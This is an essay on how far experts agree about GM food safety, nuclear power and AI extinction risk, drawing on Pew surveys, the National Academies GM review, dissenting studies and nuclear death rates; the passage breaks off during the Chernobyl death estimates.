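# Expert Consensus on GM Crops, Nuclear Power and AI Catastrophic Risk

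## The comparison and its terms

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often so that the plant resists insects or survives a weedkiller. Nuclear power is electricity made with the heat from splitting atoms. Both technologies have frightened many people for decades, though scientists have generally been less frightened than the public. Scientific bodies broadly agree that the GM food on the market is as safe to eat as conventional food, and nuclear power has caused few deaths for the amount of electricity it has produced. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer source of fear, and experts disagree widely about its dangers. AI researchers' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI range from near zero to above one half.

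People who worry about GM food or nuclear plants are often told to stop worrying because experts don't share their concern. Following this advice would be deference, which means adopting the experts' view on a question instead of the view one would reach alone. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, a paper on how such advice works, describes two studies in which Dixon showed people the sentence "90% of scientists believe that genetically modified foods are safe to consume". The message raised participants' estimates of how much scientists agreed. Overall, it did not change their own beliefs about GM food, though it had more effect on people who already viewed GM food favourably.

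Whether the same advice is relevant to AI depends on which lesson one draws from GM food and nuclear power. One possible lesson is that public fear of a new technology tends to exceed the danger. Another is that people who study a technology know its dangers better than people who do not. Both lessons lead to the same conclusion about GM food, but they can lead to different conclusions about AI because some of the people who fear it are specialists. Someone who draws the first lesson will discount these specialists' warnings, while someone who draws the second has to find out how many specialists are worried and what question they were answering when they said so.

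Much then depends on whether there is an expert consensus. This means that nearly all relevant specialists agree on a stated claim, as shown by surveys or the reports of scientific bodies. But the people in a survey may not be the relevant specialists, a majority may fall well short of nearly all, and the claim they agree on may differ from the one a reader cares about.

### Safety, policy and forecasts

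A safety question is a factual question about how much harm a technology does or is likely to do, such as whether GM maize is as safe to eat as other maize. A policy question is about what to do, such as whether shops should have to label GM maize, and the answer also depends on costs, benefits and values. Two toxicologists who agree about the maize's safety can still disagree about the label if only one thinks shoppers are entitled to know how their food was made.

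Experts' policy positions also reveal little about how dangerous they think a technology is. An engineer may think reactors extremely safe but oppose new ones because they cost too much, while a climate scientist may think a serious accident quite possible and still want more reactors to replace coal. The same goes for AI. Two researchers might both put extinction risk, the probability that humanity dies out, at 5%. One wants governments to halt the largest projects because they consider that risk intolerable. The other opposes a halt because they expect it to fail or think it would prevent too many medical discoveries.

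Deference to experts is easier to defend on questions of safety than on questions of values. A toxicologist's training bears directly on whether a protein is poisonous, and much less on how much a society should give up to avoid a small risk. Scientists seem to accept this limit on their authority, judging by a small survey of members of the scientific honour society Sigma Xi. Schalin (2025), in *The Scientific Mind*, reported that 45% of respondents disagreed, and 29% agreed, that decisions about potentially dangerous technology belong primarily to scientists and engineers. Only 169 of the 1,432 people contacted replied, and nearly three quarters of those who gave their age were 60 or over, so the survey is weak evidence at best.

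Safety questions differ in the evidence available to experts. Nuclear power has a track record, so experts can calculate its rate of harm by dividing the number of deaths by the electricity generated. They disagree about the death toll, especially about the effects of low doses of radiation, but the disagreement is about past events. Forecasting also requires assuming that the future will resemble the past in the ways that matter. That assumption has limits even for GM food. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* (2026) restates the consensus, which covers the food now available, on the condition that each new GM food needs its own testing before introduction.

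There are no past cases from which to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. Humanity's survival so far does not show that the risk of extinction has been low, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction. Experts who estimate the risk from AI rely on arguments, analogies and the behaviour of present systems. Their skill at building AI may or may not make them good at forecasting its effects on the world.

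### Medians, means and skew

Surveys on GM food and nuclear power usually ask people to choose between two answers and report the result as a single percentage. Surveys on AI risk often ask each expert for a probability, so the headline figure can depend on the method used to reduce hundreds of different answers to one number.

Suppose nine researchers give the following probabilities that AI will cause human extinction this century, in per cent:

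0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 30, 90

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the nine answers, 144, divided by nine, which gives 16%. Only two of the nine researchers gave an answer above the mean. The answers are skewed, meaning that most are close together at the low end and a few are much higher. If the most worried researcher had said 50% instead of 90%, the mean would have been about 11.6% and the median would still have been 5%.

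Skew also occurs in ordinary surveys. Schalin asked scientists to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they had personal knowledge of a colleague's fraud in the last five years. Of 166 people, 96 chose 1 (emphatic disagreement), so the median was 1. The minority who did know of fraud pulled the mean up to 1.81.

A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, which is an advantage if those answers come from people who misread the question or wanted to make a point. But a reader who thinks each of the nine researchers is equally likely to be right should use the mean, 16%, as their own probability, because the 90% answer might be correct. Neither figure shows how far the researchers agree. If all nine had said 5%, the median would be the same, but they would be much closer to a consensus.

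The share of experts who hold a view also differs from the probability they assign to it. If 88% of scientists call a food safe, that does not mean the food has an 88% chance of being safe, or that any of them sees a 12% chance of harm. Likewise, a median estimate of extinction risk of 5% does not mean that one expert in twenty expects extinction.

### The 2015 Pew survey

The best-known comparison of scientists with the public on GM food and nuclear power comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (Funk and Rainie, 2015) reports two surveys that Pew ran in the late summer and autumn of 2014. Pew surveyed 2,002 US adults by telephone and 3,748 US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) online. The AAAS is a general scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*.

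Pew found that 88% of the AAAS members thought GM food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. This gap of 51 percentage points was the largest on any of the 13 issues Pew compared. Among the members, 65% favoured building more nuclear power plants and 33% opposed it, while 45% of the public were in favour and 51% were opposed.

Part of the gap on GM food may come from doubt that there is any expertise to defer to. Pew Research Center reported that 67% of the public thought scientists lacked a clear understanding of the health effects of GM crops, while 28% thought they had one. College graduates were split almost evenly on safety, 49% to 47%. People who believe that scientists do not yet understand the health effects have no reason to adopt their view, so repeating that 88% of scientists agree will do little to persuade them.

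The GM item is a safety question and the nuclear item is a policy question, so the two results show different things about the two technologies, although people often quote them side by side as if they were equivalent. Pew asked the AAAS members whether they favoured more nuclear power plants, and the answer depends on cost, climate and the alternatives as well as the danger. The same members opposed more offshore oil drilling by 66% to 32%, and 77% of them called climate change a very serious problem. Some of the support for nuclear power is probably support for electricity without carbon emissions.

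Later polls show that public support for nuclear power depends on more than views of its safety. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that, among Americans who favoured more plants in 2025, 40% gave as a main reason that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, and only 13% that it was safe. Among opponents, 44% cited safety. Support also varies with the policy in the question. In the same poll, 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favoured more nuclear plants. In Pew's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats said that the federal government should encourage nuclear power. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 45% of respondents favoured a plant in their own area.

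The two results also differ in how much agreement they show. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* (2016) describes the 88% as a near consensus, which seems fair, though about one member in eight did not call GM food safe. The 65% on nuclear power is only a clear majority on a contested matter, with a third of the members opposed. This difference is not necessarily due to one question being about safety and the other about policy. Only 68% of the members thought food grown with pesticides was safe to eat, while 89% favoured the use of animals in research and 86% wanted childhood vaccines to be compulsory, which are both policy questions.

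Most of Pew's respondents were specialists in neither field. AAAS membership is open to anyone, about half of the respondents worked in biomedical disciplines, and Funk and Rainie wrote that they did not intend the sample to represent all US scientists. Later in 2015, Pew Research Center's *An Elaboration of AAAS Scientists' Views* examined the 1,627 members who held a doctorate in a natural science, medicine or mathematics and worked full time. Of these, 90% called GM food safe, hardly more than in the whole sample, and 65% favoured more nuclear plants, the same share as in the whole sample. Among those with a recent research grant, 91% called GM food safe. These groups make up a large part of the full sample, so some similarity is inevitable. Still, the figure for GM food does not seem to depend on who counts as a scientist.

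The nuclear figure depends more on which scientists count as experts. Pew Research Center's *Elaborating on the Views of AAAS Scientists, Issue by Issue* reports support for new nuclear plants at 79% among physicists, 75% among engineers and 66% among Earth scientists. It is hard to say who the relevant specialists are on a policy question. Physicists know more than most people about how a reactor works, but not obviously more about what it costs to build or whether the money would do more good elsewhere, so their higher support does not establish that support rises with knowledge. The broad disciplines do not identify the specialists on GM food either, because, as Pew Research Center warned, members of a discipline may have no particular expertise in the topic of the question.

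Pew invited 19,984 members and 18.8% replied, so the results could also be distorted by non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Pew weighted the answers to match the membership by type of member, fellowship status and availability of an email address, but this does not correct for differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents within those groups. By rough arithmetic, the share of all invited members calling GM food safe would fall to one half if only about 41% of non-respondents held that view. They would then be nearly as sceptical as the general public, which is hard to believe of people who join a scientific society. Support for nuclear plants would fall to one half if about 47% of non-respondents favoured them, a much smaller departure from the 65% among those who replied.

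No known later survey put both questions to a broad group of scientists, and writers on the subject still rely on the old one, as *The state of the ‘GMO’ debate* did in 2022. In related work, *Quantitative stakeholder-driven assessment of radiation protection issues via a PIANOFORTE online survey* reports 73% support for nuclear plants in a European sample of mostly radiation-protection professionals. They are closer to the subject than most AAAS members, but the statements they agreed with described nuclear power as a valuable low-carbon source, so this was again a policy question, and a leading one. Schalin did not ask about GM food or nuclear power, but did ask whether AI's potential harms outweigh its potential benefits. The most common answer, from 47%, was neither agreement nor disagreement.

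The scientists' figures date from 2014, and public opinion has changed since then. Pew Research Center found that 43% of US adults favoured more nuclear plants in 2020 and 59% did in 2025. If scientists' views have not changed, the gap has shrunk from 20 points to six, but nobody can know that without a new survey of scientists.

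## GM food: what scientific bodies agree on and who dissents

The scientific consensus is that GM foods now on the market pose no greater risk to health than their conventional counterparts, and that each new product needs its own assessment before it goes on sale. This does not imply that GM food is free of risk, since conventional food isn't either, or that any plant a laboratory might produce would be safe to eat. It also does not imply that GM crops have been good for farmers or farmland, where the findings are more mixed.

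The most thorough review behind this consensus is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), written by a 20-member committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. In announcing it, the National Academies reported "no substantiated evidence of a difference in risks to human health" between the GM crops on sale and conventionally bred ones. The World Health Organization's *Food, genetically modified* similarly describes the GM foods on the international market as "not likely to present risks for human health". It adds that nobody can make a general statement about the safety of all GM foods, because different foods contain different genes inserted in different ways.

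Two other well-known statements are broader than WHO's because they are about the method of making a plant, not particular foods that have passed an assessment. In October 2012 the board of the AAAS declared that "crop improvement by the modern molecular techniques of biotechnology is safe". The board also quoted the European Commission, which had concluded in a 2010 review of research it funded that GM organisms are "not per se more risky than e.g. conventional plant breeding technologies". The review covered more than 130 projects and 500 independent research groups over 25 years. If the method adds no danger of its own, there is good reason to expect the next GM food to be safe, but this does not replace testing that food.

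The AAAS board made its statement to oppose compulsory labels on GM food, so it combined a safety claim with a policy position. In a letter, 21 scientists and physicians objected that the board was trampling on consumers' right to make informed choices. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, reproduced the letter in *Scientists reject decision by AAAS board to oppose GMO labeling*. The board also wrote that each new GM crop must undergo rigorous testing to gain approval in the United States. This overstated the legal position because, as GMWatch pointed out, the Food and Drug Administration's testing programme was voluntary.

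### How the National Academies committee tested the claim

The committee heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 documents and comments from the public. Most of its evidence concerned resistance to insects and resistance to weedkillers in maize, soybean and cotton. Farmers grew crops with one or both traits on about 12% of the world's planted cropland in 2015. The committee declined to make sweeping statements about GM crops, partly because a trait that changes a plant's nutritional content, for example, would probably have quite different effects from one that lets it survive a weedkiller.

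Much of the health evidence comes from feeding studies, in which researchers give GM food to one group of animals, usually rodents, and conventional food to another. The groups are small, so a study can easily miss a real difference, or find a statistically significant one that has no bearing on health. The National Academies committee thought the design of many of these studies was less than ideal, but judged that the large body of experiments was sufficient evidence that GM food had not harmed the animals. It also found that neither the health of farm livestock nor their efficiency at turning feed into weight had worsened after farmers began using GM feed. Livestock records cover far more animals than any laboratory experiment, but farmers slaughter most livestock young, so the records are less useful for detecting diseases that take years to develop.

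In a chemical comparison, a developer grows a GM plant alongside a conventional variety that is nearly identical genetically and measures the nutrients and other substances in each. These tests have found statistically significant differences, but regulators have judged that these fall within the range found among conventional varieties. In most cases, newer methods that measure a plant's RNA, proteins or small molecules in bulk have also found differences that are small compared with natural variation. These comparisons can show whether a GM plant is chemically unusual, but they can't show that an unusual plant is dangerous, and the older tests miss changes in any substance they don't measure.

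Allergies are harder to rule out because no animal model can predict them. Researchers check whether the new protein resembles a known allergen. If it does, they test it on people with the related allergy. If it doesn't, they check whether simulated gut fluid digests it, since known food allergens tend to resist digestion. The committee noted that the simulated fluid is highly acidic and many people's gut fluid is not. It also accepted that tests before sale could miss an allergen people had never been exposed to, and that monitoring after sale would be useful but difficult.

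The committee's most direct evidence on human health came from comparing disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where people have eaten very little. If GM food had caused a large rise in some disease, its rate should have risen more in North America than in Europe. The committee found no such difference in the diseases that members of the public had asked about. Diagnoses of coeliac disease, for instance, began rising in the United States before GM crops arrived and appear to have risen similarly in Britain. The rise in autism also followed a similar pattern in both countries.

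This method compares whole populations, so it cannot compare people who ate a lot of GM food with people who ate little. If 1,000 people per million develop a disease each year and GM food adds another ten, a small change in diet, smoking or diagnosis on one side of the Atlantic would hide the increase. The committee acknowledged several sources of bias in the data, which it said it used because there were no long-term studies of individuals.

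None of these lines of evidence would be convincing alone, but they have different weaknesses. The feeding studies would have to miss a serious hazard, livestock would have to stay healthy despite it, and it would have to be undetectable in the disease figures of two countries with a combined population of hundreds of millions. It seems fair to conclude that GM foods on sale in 2016 did not cause large or common harms. The committee said that small or slow effects are harder to exclude, and that this is true of any new food.

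The consensus on GM food gives little guidance to someone worried about glyphosate, the weedkiller that most herbicide-resistant crops tolerate. The WHO's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. Common Dreams' *Industry Influence Clouds New GMO Report* (2016) quotes Philip Landrigan, a dean at Mount Sinai School of Medicine, who called the committee's treatment of increased herbicide use "a serious omission". The committee did report the dispute over glyphosate but did not resolve it.

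### Yields, weeds and farmers

The committee's findings outside health were more qualified. Insect-resistant crops carry genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which make the plant produce a protein that destroys cells in an insect's gut. The committee found that farmers sprayed less insecticide on Bt maize and cotton, and that these crops had reduced losses where pests were severe and farmers had no practical chemical control. The size of the benefit is uncertain, partly because farmers who buy Bt seed may have other advantages over those who don't.

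National statistics show that American yields of maize, soybean and cotton were rising before GM varieties arrived, and the committee found no significant change in the rate afterwards. This is compatible with experiments indicating that GM traits contribute to yields. Existing GM crops protect a harvest from pests and weeds but do not raise the plant's maximum potential yield.

Weeds in many places have also evolved resistance to glyphosate after repeated spraying. American regulators slowed resistance in insects by requiring Bt plants to make enough toxin to kill partly resistant insects, and requiring farmers to plant some non-Bt crops nearby. Insects not exposed to the toxin survive on those crops and mate with the few resistant ones, which keeps resistance rare. Resistance has appeared where farmers or seed companies did not follow this strategy, and it is widespread in India's pink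 bollworms, which attack cotton. The committee found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but it warned that long-term changes are hard to assess. For example, researchers had not agreed on whether glyphosate had contributed to the decline of monarch butterflies.

The committee's report covers economic effects as well as food safety, and it does not endorse GM crops without reservation. Farmers who adopted the crops generally benefited, although results varied widely. Many small farmers gained in the early years, but the committee thought that lasting gains would depend on credit, affordable supplies and access to markets. Seed costs could also deter poor farmers, who would lose that money if the crop failed. In the United States and Brazil, the supply of non-GM seed had shrunk where GM varieties were popular.

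### The 2015 statement of dissent

The best-known challenge to the consensus is *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues, 2015), which reproduces a joint statement that more than 300 people had signed by December 2013. The signatories argued that the evidence is too scarce and contradictory to conclude that GM organisms are either safe or unsafe.

One of their arguments is that more than 160 countries have backed international rules under which national authorities assess each GM organism separately. They argue that governments wouldn't have spent years negotiating such rules if they thought GM food was safe in general. But WHO's statement of the consensus includes separate assessment, and a regulator can require it while believing that every product assessed so far is safe. The argument is stronger against the AAAS board's sentence about the safety of the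 technique.

Hilbeck and colleagues also argue that advocates of GM food exaggerate scientific bodies' support for it. An expert panel of the Royal Society of Canada had called it "scientifically unjustifiable" to presume GM foods safe without rigorous testing, and the British Medical Association had said that many questions about long-term effects remained open. Both are real qualifications, though the first is again a demand for testing. By contrast, the Royal Society's *GM plants* (2016), a guide from Britain's national academy of sciences, calls the GM produce on sale "at least as safe to eat" as other food.

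Their criticism of the European Commission's review is stronger. The food-safety project in that review was designed to develop assessment methods. Its report cited only five published animal-feeding studies, none of which tested a GM food on sale or lasted longer than 90 days. The figures of 130 projects and 500 research groups are therefore a poor guide to how much the research revealed about food on the market.

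The statement's point about human evidence is partly out of date. Hilbeck and colleagues wrote that there had been no epidemiological studies of GM food, and that without labels nobody in North America could trace who had eaten it. The following year, the National Academies published a comparison of disease trends between countries, which did not require labels. It did not include the studies of individuals that the signatories wanted.

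The signatories are not a sample of the relevant specialists. Scientists and academics needed a PhD-level qualification to sign, legal experts needed a law degree, and social scientists were also eligible. A petition also doesn't show how many people read it and declined to sign. Three hundred dissenters worldwide are compatible with a near consensus. In Pew's survey, 88% of AAAS members called GM food safe, yet roughly 450 respondents did not. That survey also weakens the complaint that the AAAS board could not be assumed to represent its members, at least on safety.

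Other critics criticised the authors' affiliations. Folta (2015), in *We Declare No Consensus!*, described them as academics, activists and associates of campaign groups who had all publicly opposed GM crops. The article's own list of affiliations partly supports this. Seven of the 15 authors belonged to the board or secretariat of the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility (ENSSER), which hosted the statement, and others came from Consumers Union and the Indian group Navdanya. The list also includes researchers at King's College London, Lancaster University and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. These affiliations are a reason to check the authors' claims, but they don't change the fact that the Commission's five feeding studies were short.

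Some of the disagreement may depend on how much evidence people want before calling a food safe. Biddle, in *“Antiscience Zealotry”?*, argues that differences in values explain the dispute over GM crops better than bias, dishonesty or ignorance on either side. He draws on inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim. Someone who thinks it much worse to approve a harmful food than to reject a harmless one will reasonably demand more evidence. This account fits Hilbeck and colleagues well, since they ask for longer and more independent studies and do not claim to have shown harm. It is less helpful for studies that do claim to have found harm.

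### Krimsky's review and the studies that report harm

In a 2015 review, Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of environmental policy at Tufts University, called the consensus on GM food illusory. According to the Bioscience Resource Project's *GMO and Health Risks*, a sympathetic account, Krimsky set out to assess the belief that GM crops, including those not yet on sale, are inherently safe and need no testing. None of the four bodies quoted above holds that belief, and WHO explicitly rejects it, so disproving it would not disprove the narrower consensus.

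Krimsky's other finding is more directly relevant to foods already sold. Naked Capitalism's *The GM Labeling Law to End All Labeling Laws* (2015) reports that he found 26 animal-feeding studies showing "adverse effects or uncertainties". This category is loose, because a study can report uncertainty without finding any harm.

Supporters of GM food cite much larger numbers of studies. The Genetic Literacy Project's *With 2000+ global studies affirming safety, GM foods among most analyzed subjects* (2013) describes an Italian review of 1,783 studies on safety and environmental effects, which found no significant hazard directly connected with GM crops. But that count includes environmental research, and Hilbeck and colleagues had complained that similar lists contain studies of milk yield and weight gain, which were not designed to detect poisoning. *Cornell Alliance for Science Evaluation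 of Consensus on Genetically Modified Food Safety* (Antoniou and Robinson, 2017) similarly criticizes a project in which volunteers were scoring more than 12,000 studies from their abstracts alone. Robinson works for GMWatch, but the criticism seems right. The number of studies, whether 26 or 1,783, means little without an assessment of their quality.

Sánchez and Parrott (2017), in *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects*, reviewed 35 papers that critics often cite. They estimated that these made up fewer than 5% of all safety studies on GM food and animal feed. They concluded that all 35 broke at least one basic standard for such research. The most common problems concerned diet. One Italian group co-authored 11 of the papers. In its nine studies of GM soya, it never measured isoflavones, plant compounds that resemble female sex hormones and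 vary widely between soya varieties, so any effect in the animals could have come from the soya variety rather than the added gene. In another study, which reported an immune response in mice, the GM maize contained 1,300 micrograms per kilogram of a fungal toxin, above the permitted maximum of 750.

Other studies made so many comparisons that some were bound to look alarming by chance. If a researcher compares two groups of identical animals on 20 unrelated measures, and treats any difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time as significant, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 64%. *Published GMO studies find no evidence of harm* (2016) reanalysed data from several widely debated papers to account for this, and found that the evidence of harm was often too weak to distinguish from chance.

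Sánchez and Parrott make a good case that these 35 papers do not establish harm. They did not apply their checklist to the other 95% of studies, so they cannot use it to show that those studies were better, and the National Academies committee also found fault with many feeding studies. Sánchez worked for ChileBio, an industry association funded by companies that develop GM crops, which critics of GM food could fairly call a conflict of interest.

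Sánchez and Parrott also examined conflicts of interest. They found that 40% of the 35 papers were free of financial or professional conflicts, against 58% of 698 reports in the wider literature on GM food safety. The breakdown is less damning to the critics than those percentages suggest. Of the 35 papers, 14 had no conflict, 17 did not disclose who had paid for the work, and only four had an identifiable conflict, including two that received money from Greenpeace.

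Researchers also disagree about whether industry money affects results. *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies* describes two earlier investigations that found conflicts of interest at similar rates. Sánchez concluded that they were too rare to be a serious problem, while Diels and colleagues examined 94 articles and found a significant link between conflicts and outcomes. Companies could produce such a link without distorting research, by dropping products that fail early tests and paying for full studies only of those they expect to pass. The link is still a good reason to want studies from people with no stake in the results, and the National Academies committee recommended public funding for independent follow-up whenever early results are unclear.

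### The Séralini rat study

The most famous study claiming harm came from Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France. For two years, his group studied rats given NK603 (a GM maize that tolerates the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup) or Roundup itself. In September 2012 they reported in *Food and Chemical Toxicology* that the maize and the weedkiller caused serious disease, including tumours.

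Each treatment group in Séralini's study had ten rats of each sex. Under OECD guidelines, ten is enough for a 90-day test, but the recommended minimum is 20 for a two-year study of chemical toxicity and 50 for a study of cancer. The rats were Sprague-Dawleys, which often develop tumours as they age. Food Safety News' *Controversial Seralini GMO Study Retracted from Journal* (2013) cites estimates that as many as 70% of males and 87% of females get cancer naturally.

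If 70% of untreated male rats develop cancer, a group of ten will contain seven with cancer on average. By chance, about 15% of such groups will contain nine or ten, and another 15% will contain five or fewer. A researcher who compared several groups of this size could easily see a large difference between rats on a harmless diet and rats on an ordinary one.

The journal retracted the paper in November 2013, after the authors refused to withdraw it. Scientific American's *Study Linking Genetically Modified Corn to Rat Tumors Is Retracted* reports that the publisher, Elsevier, found no evidence of fraud but said that the number and type of rats ruled out definitive conclusions. The authors rejected this reasoning and wrote, "We maintain our conclusions", in a reply that appears in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Seralini GMO-rats paper to be retracted* (2013). *Environmental Sciences Europe*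 republished the study in June 2014 and later published the Hilbeck statement, whose authors included Nicolas Defarge, who belonged to Séralini's group.

Each side accused the other of improper influence. Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues (2014), in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, complained that a former employee of Monsanto, the company that developed NK603, had become an editor at the journal after writing to criticise their study. Sánchez and Parrott noted in response that an author of a review critical of GM food had been an editor there when the journal accepted the paper, and that Séralini's work had support from a French research group whose main funder also backed campaigns against GM crops.

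Séralini's supporters have a fair point about the retraction. The journal's editors knew the number and strain of rats when they accepted the paper, and inconclusive results are an odd reason to retract work that the publisher did not call incorrect. Loening (2015), in *A challenge to scientific integrity*, defended the study on similar grounds and thought its critics were more vehement than their evidence justified. But even if the retraction was unfair, the results are still inconclusive, and the republished study used the same number of rats.

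The supporters also pointed out that Monsanto's tests of NK603 used about the same number of rats per group. Those tests lasted 90 days, and young rats develop few tumours in that time, so chance differences in tumour numbers were much less of a problem. Still, a small study is weak evidence whether it reports harm, as Séralini's did, or finds none. The case for the safety of GM maize has to rest on the whole body of feeding studies, along with the chemical and human data.

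### European rules for gene-edited plants

Newer techniques have reopened the question of which plants need a separate safety assessment. CRISPR, a tool first described in 2012, lets a breeder change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that plants made with such techniques fall under the EU's 2001 GM legislation. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026.

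The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the two categories of plants in the new regulation. Category 1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities confirm that a plant qualifies, most GM rules no longer apply to it. Its seed bags must be labelled, but food made from it need not be. Category 2 plants have larger or more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

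A plant cannot enter category 1 if its edits make it tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide. These two traits have the longest record in food, so food safety alone can hardly explain why they stay under the stricter rules. The spread of resistant weeds and insects may be a better reason.

Scientific agencies have disagreed about category 1. In early 2024 the French food safety agency, ANSES, criticised the criteria in the Commission's proposal. One criterion allowed breeders to insert or replace up to 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, at a time. According to a passage quoted by the French campaign site Inf'OGM, ANSES found no scientific justification for judging equivalence by the size of a change. The agency also wanted regulators to consider possible risks from category 1 plants.

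The European Parliament then asked EFSA for its view of the French analysis. The Fresh Produce Consortium's *EFSA GMO Panel comment on New Genomic Techniques* (2024) reports the panel's answer that plants with the types and numbers of changes in the proposal already exist as a result of natural mutation or random mutagenesis. In random mutagenesis, breeders expose plants to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants. EFSA later told members of the Parliament that category 1 plants carry no additional risks compared with conventionally bred ones, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA maintains its position that there are no risks* (2024).

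EFSA and ANSES can both be right on the facts. Changing a single letter of DNA can disable a gene, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, as ANSES implied. But the same is true of the mutations that conventional breeders rely on, and regulators do not require a GM assessment for the resulting plants. EFSA's argument holds if conventional breeding is the right standard of comparison. People have reason to resist the argument if they think Europe checks conventional plants too little, or that editing will let breeders combine changes that would rarely occur together by chance.

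Opinion outside the agencies was divided, as in earlier debates. Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, called a limit of 20 genetic changes arbitrary in *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026) and estimated that more than 90% of the new plants could reach the market without a compulsory environmental risk assessment. ENSSER's *EU, stop fooling yourself* called it a delusion to think such plants are as safe as conventional ones. The DFG, Germany's main public funder of research, welcomed the law in *New Breeding Techniques for Plants* (2026). In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) listed the excluded traits and the ban in organic farming among the law's remaining limitations.

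It is harder to defer to experts on category 1 gene-edited plants than on the GM foods already on sale. Half of the older consensus is that each GM food should be assessed separately, and category 1 plants will mostly not be. People who want to defer to experts on these plants have to rely on EFSA's comparison with conventional breeding, which a national agency has disputed in part, and Europeans do not yet have a record of eating them. The new rules apply from 17 July 2028, and the old ones cover gene-edited plants until then.

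## Nuclear power: the accident record, low radiation doses and new plants

Someone who cites experts in favour of nuclear power may mean their views on how many people it has harmed, how small doses of radiation affect health, or whether to build more plants. Experts agree closely about the harm so far, except for the long-term toll of the Chernobyl accident. They mostly agree that regulators should treat every dose of radiation as slightly dangerous, but disagree about whether very small doses are harmful. They have no consensus on building more plants, and the 65% support among AAAS members in Pew's survey is about as much agreement as anyone has found in a broad group of scientists.

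### Deaths per unit of electricity

Coal produces far more of the world's electricity than nuclear power does, so it would probably kill more people even if the two were equally dangerous. Researchers therefore compare deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity. One terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year, according to *Nuclear Energy*, a page on the Oxford-based research website Our World in Data. The rates below come from Our World in Data (2026).

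| Source | Deaths per TWh | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | Air pollution and accidents |
| Gas | 2.8 | Air pollution and accidents |
| Wind | 0.04 | Accidents |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Chernobyl and Fukushima, including deaths from evacuation |
| Solar | 0.02 | Accidents |

The figures for coal and gas come from a 2007 paper in *The Lancet* by Markandya and Wilkinson, who estimated deaths from air pollution around European power stations and added fatal accidents. Those for wind and solar come from a database of accidents that Sovacool and colleagues published in 2016. For nuclear power, Our World in Data assumed 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, and divided the total by the 96,876 TWh that reactors produced between 1965 and 2021:

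(433 + 2,314) ÷ 96,876 ≈ 0.03 deaths per TWh

The coal and nuclear figures are not quite comparable. Nearly all the coal deaths are projections, because doctors can't identify which people power-station smoke has killed. Researchers estimate how much a given amount of pollution raises the death rate and multiply by the number of people who breathe it. The nuclear figure leaves out the equivalent projection for the many millions of people who received small doses from Chernobyl. It also leaves out uranium miners, some of whom have died of lung cancer after breathing radon underground. Markandya and Wilkinson's own estimate for nuclear power, 0.07, did include workers and routine emissions.

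The rates also depend on where and how people use each source. Published estimates for coal range from about 15 deaths per TWh in the United States to 160 in China. One estimate for rooftop solar panels is 0.44, about twenty times the figure in the table, presumably because installers fall off roofs. The differences between nuclear, wind and solar are too small and too sensitive to method to support a ranking, but coal's death rate is far higher than all three whichever of these estimates is used.

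### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and burned for about ten days. The main scientific authority on the consequences is UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that has assessed the effects of radiation since 1955. It reported that two workers died in the immediate aftermath and that 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation sickness. Of those 134, 28 died within months. Another 19 had died by 2006, mostly of causes that UNSCEAR did not link to radiation.

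The clearest effect of the Chernobyl accident on the public was thyroid cancer in people who were children at the time, many of whom drank milk containing radioactive iodine. UNSCEAR counted more than 6,000 cases by 2005, 15 of them fatal. It later estimated that radiation caused about a quarter of the roughly 19,000 cases diagnosed in this group by 2015. Researchers could detect the increase because thyroid cancer is rare in children, and few patients died because it is usually treatable.

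These are the dozens of confirmed deaths that defenders of nuclear power usually cite. Estimates in the thousands add cancers that nobody can observe individually. The researchers behind them took the dose that a population received and multiplied it by a risk per unit of dose, which they derived mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs. The results differ largely because the researchers included different populations:

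- The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths in 2005 among the 600,000 people with the highest doses.
- The World Health Organization added about 5,000 deaths among several million people in less contaminated parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia.
- Cardis and colleagues (2006) included the rest of Europe and projected 16,000 deaths by 2065, with an uncertainty range from 6,700 to 38,000.
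- Fairlie and Sumner, in a 2006 report for a Green member of the European Parliament, included the whole world and arrived at 30,000 to 60,000.

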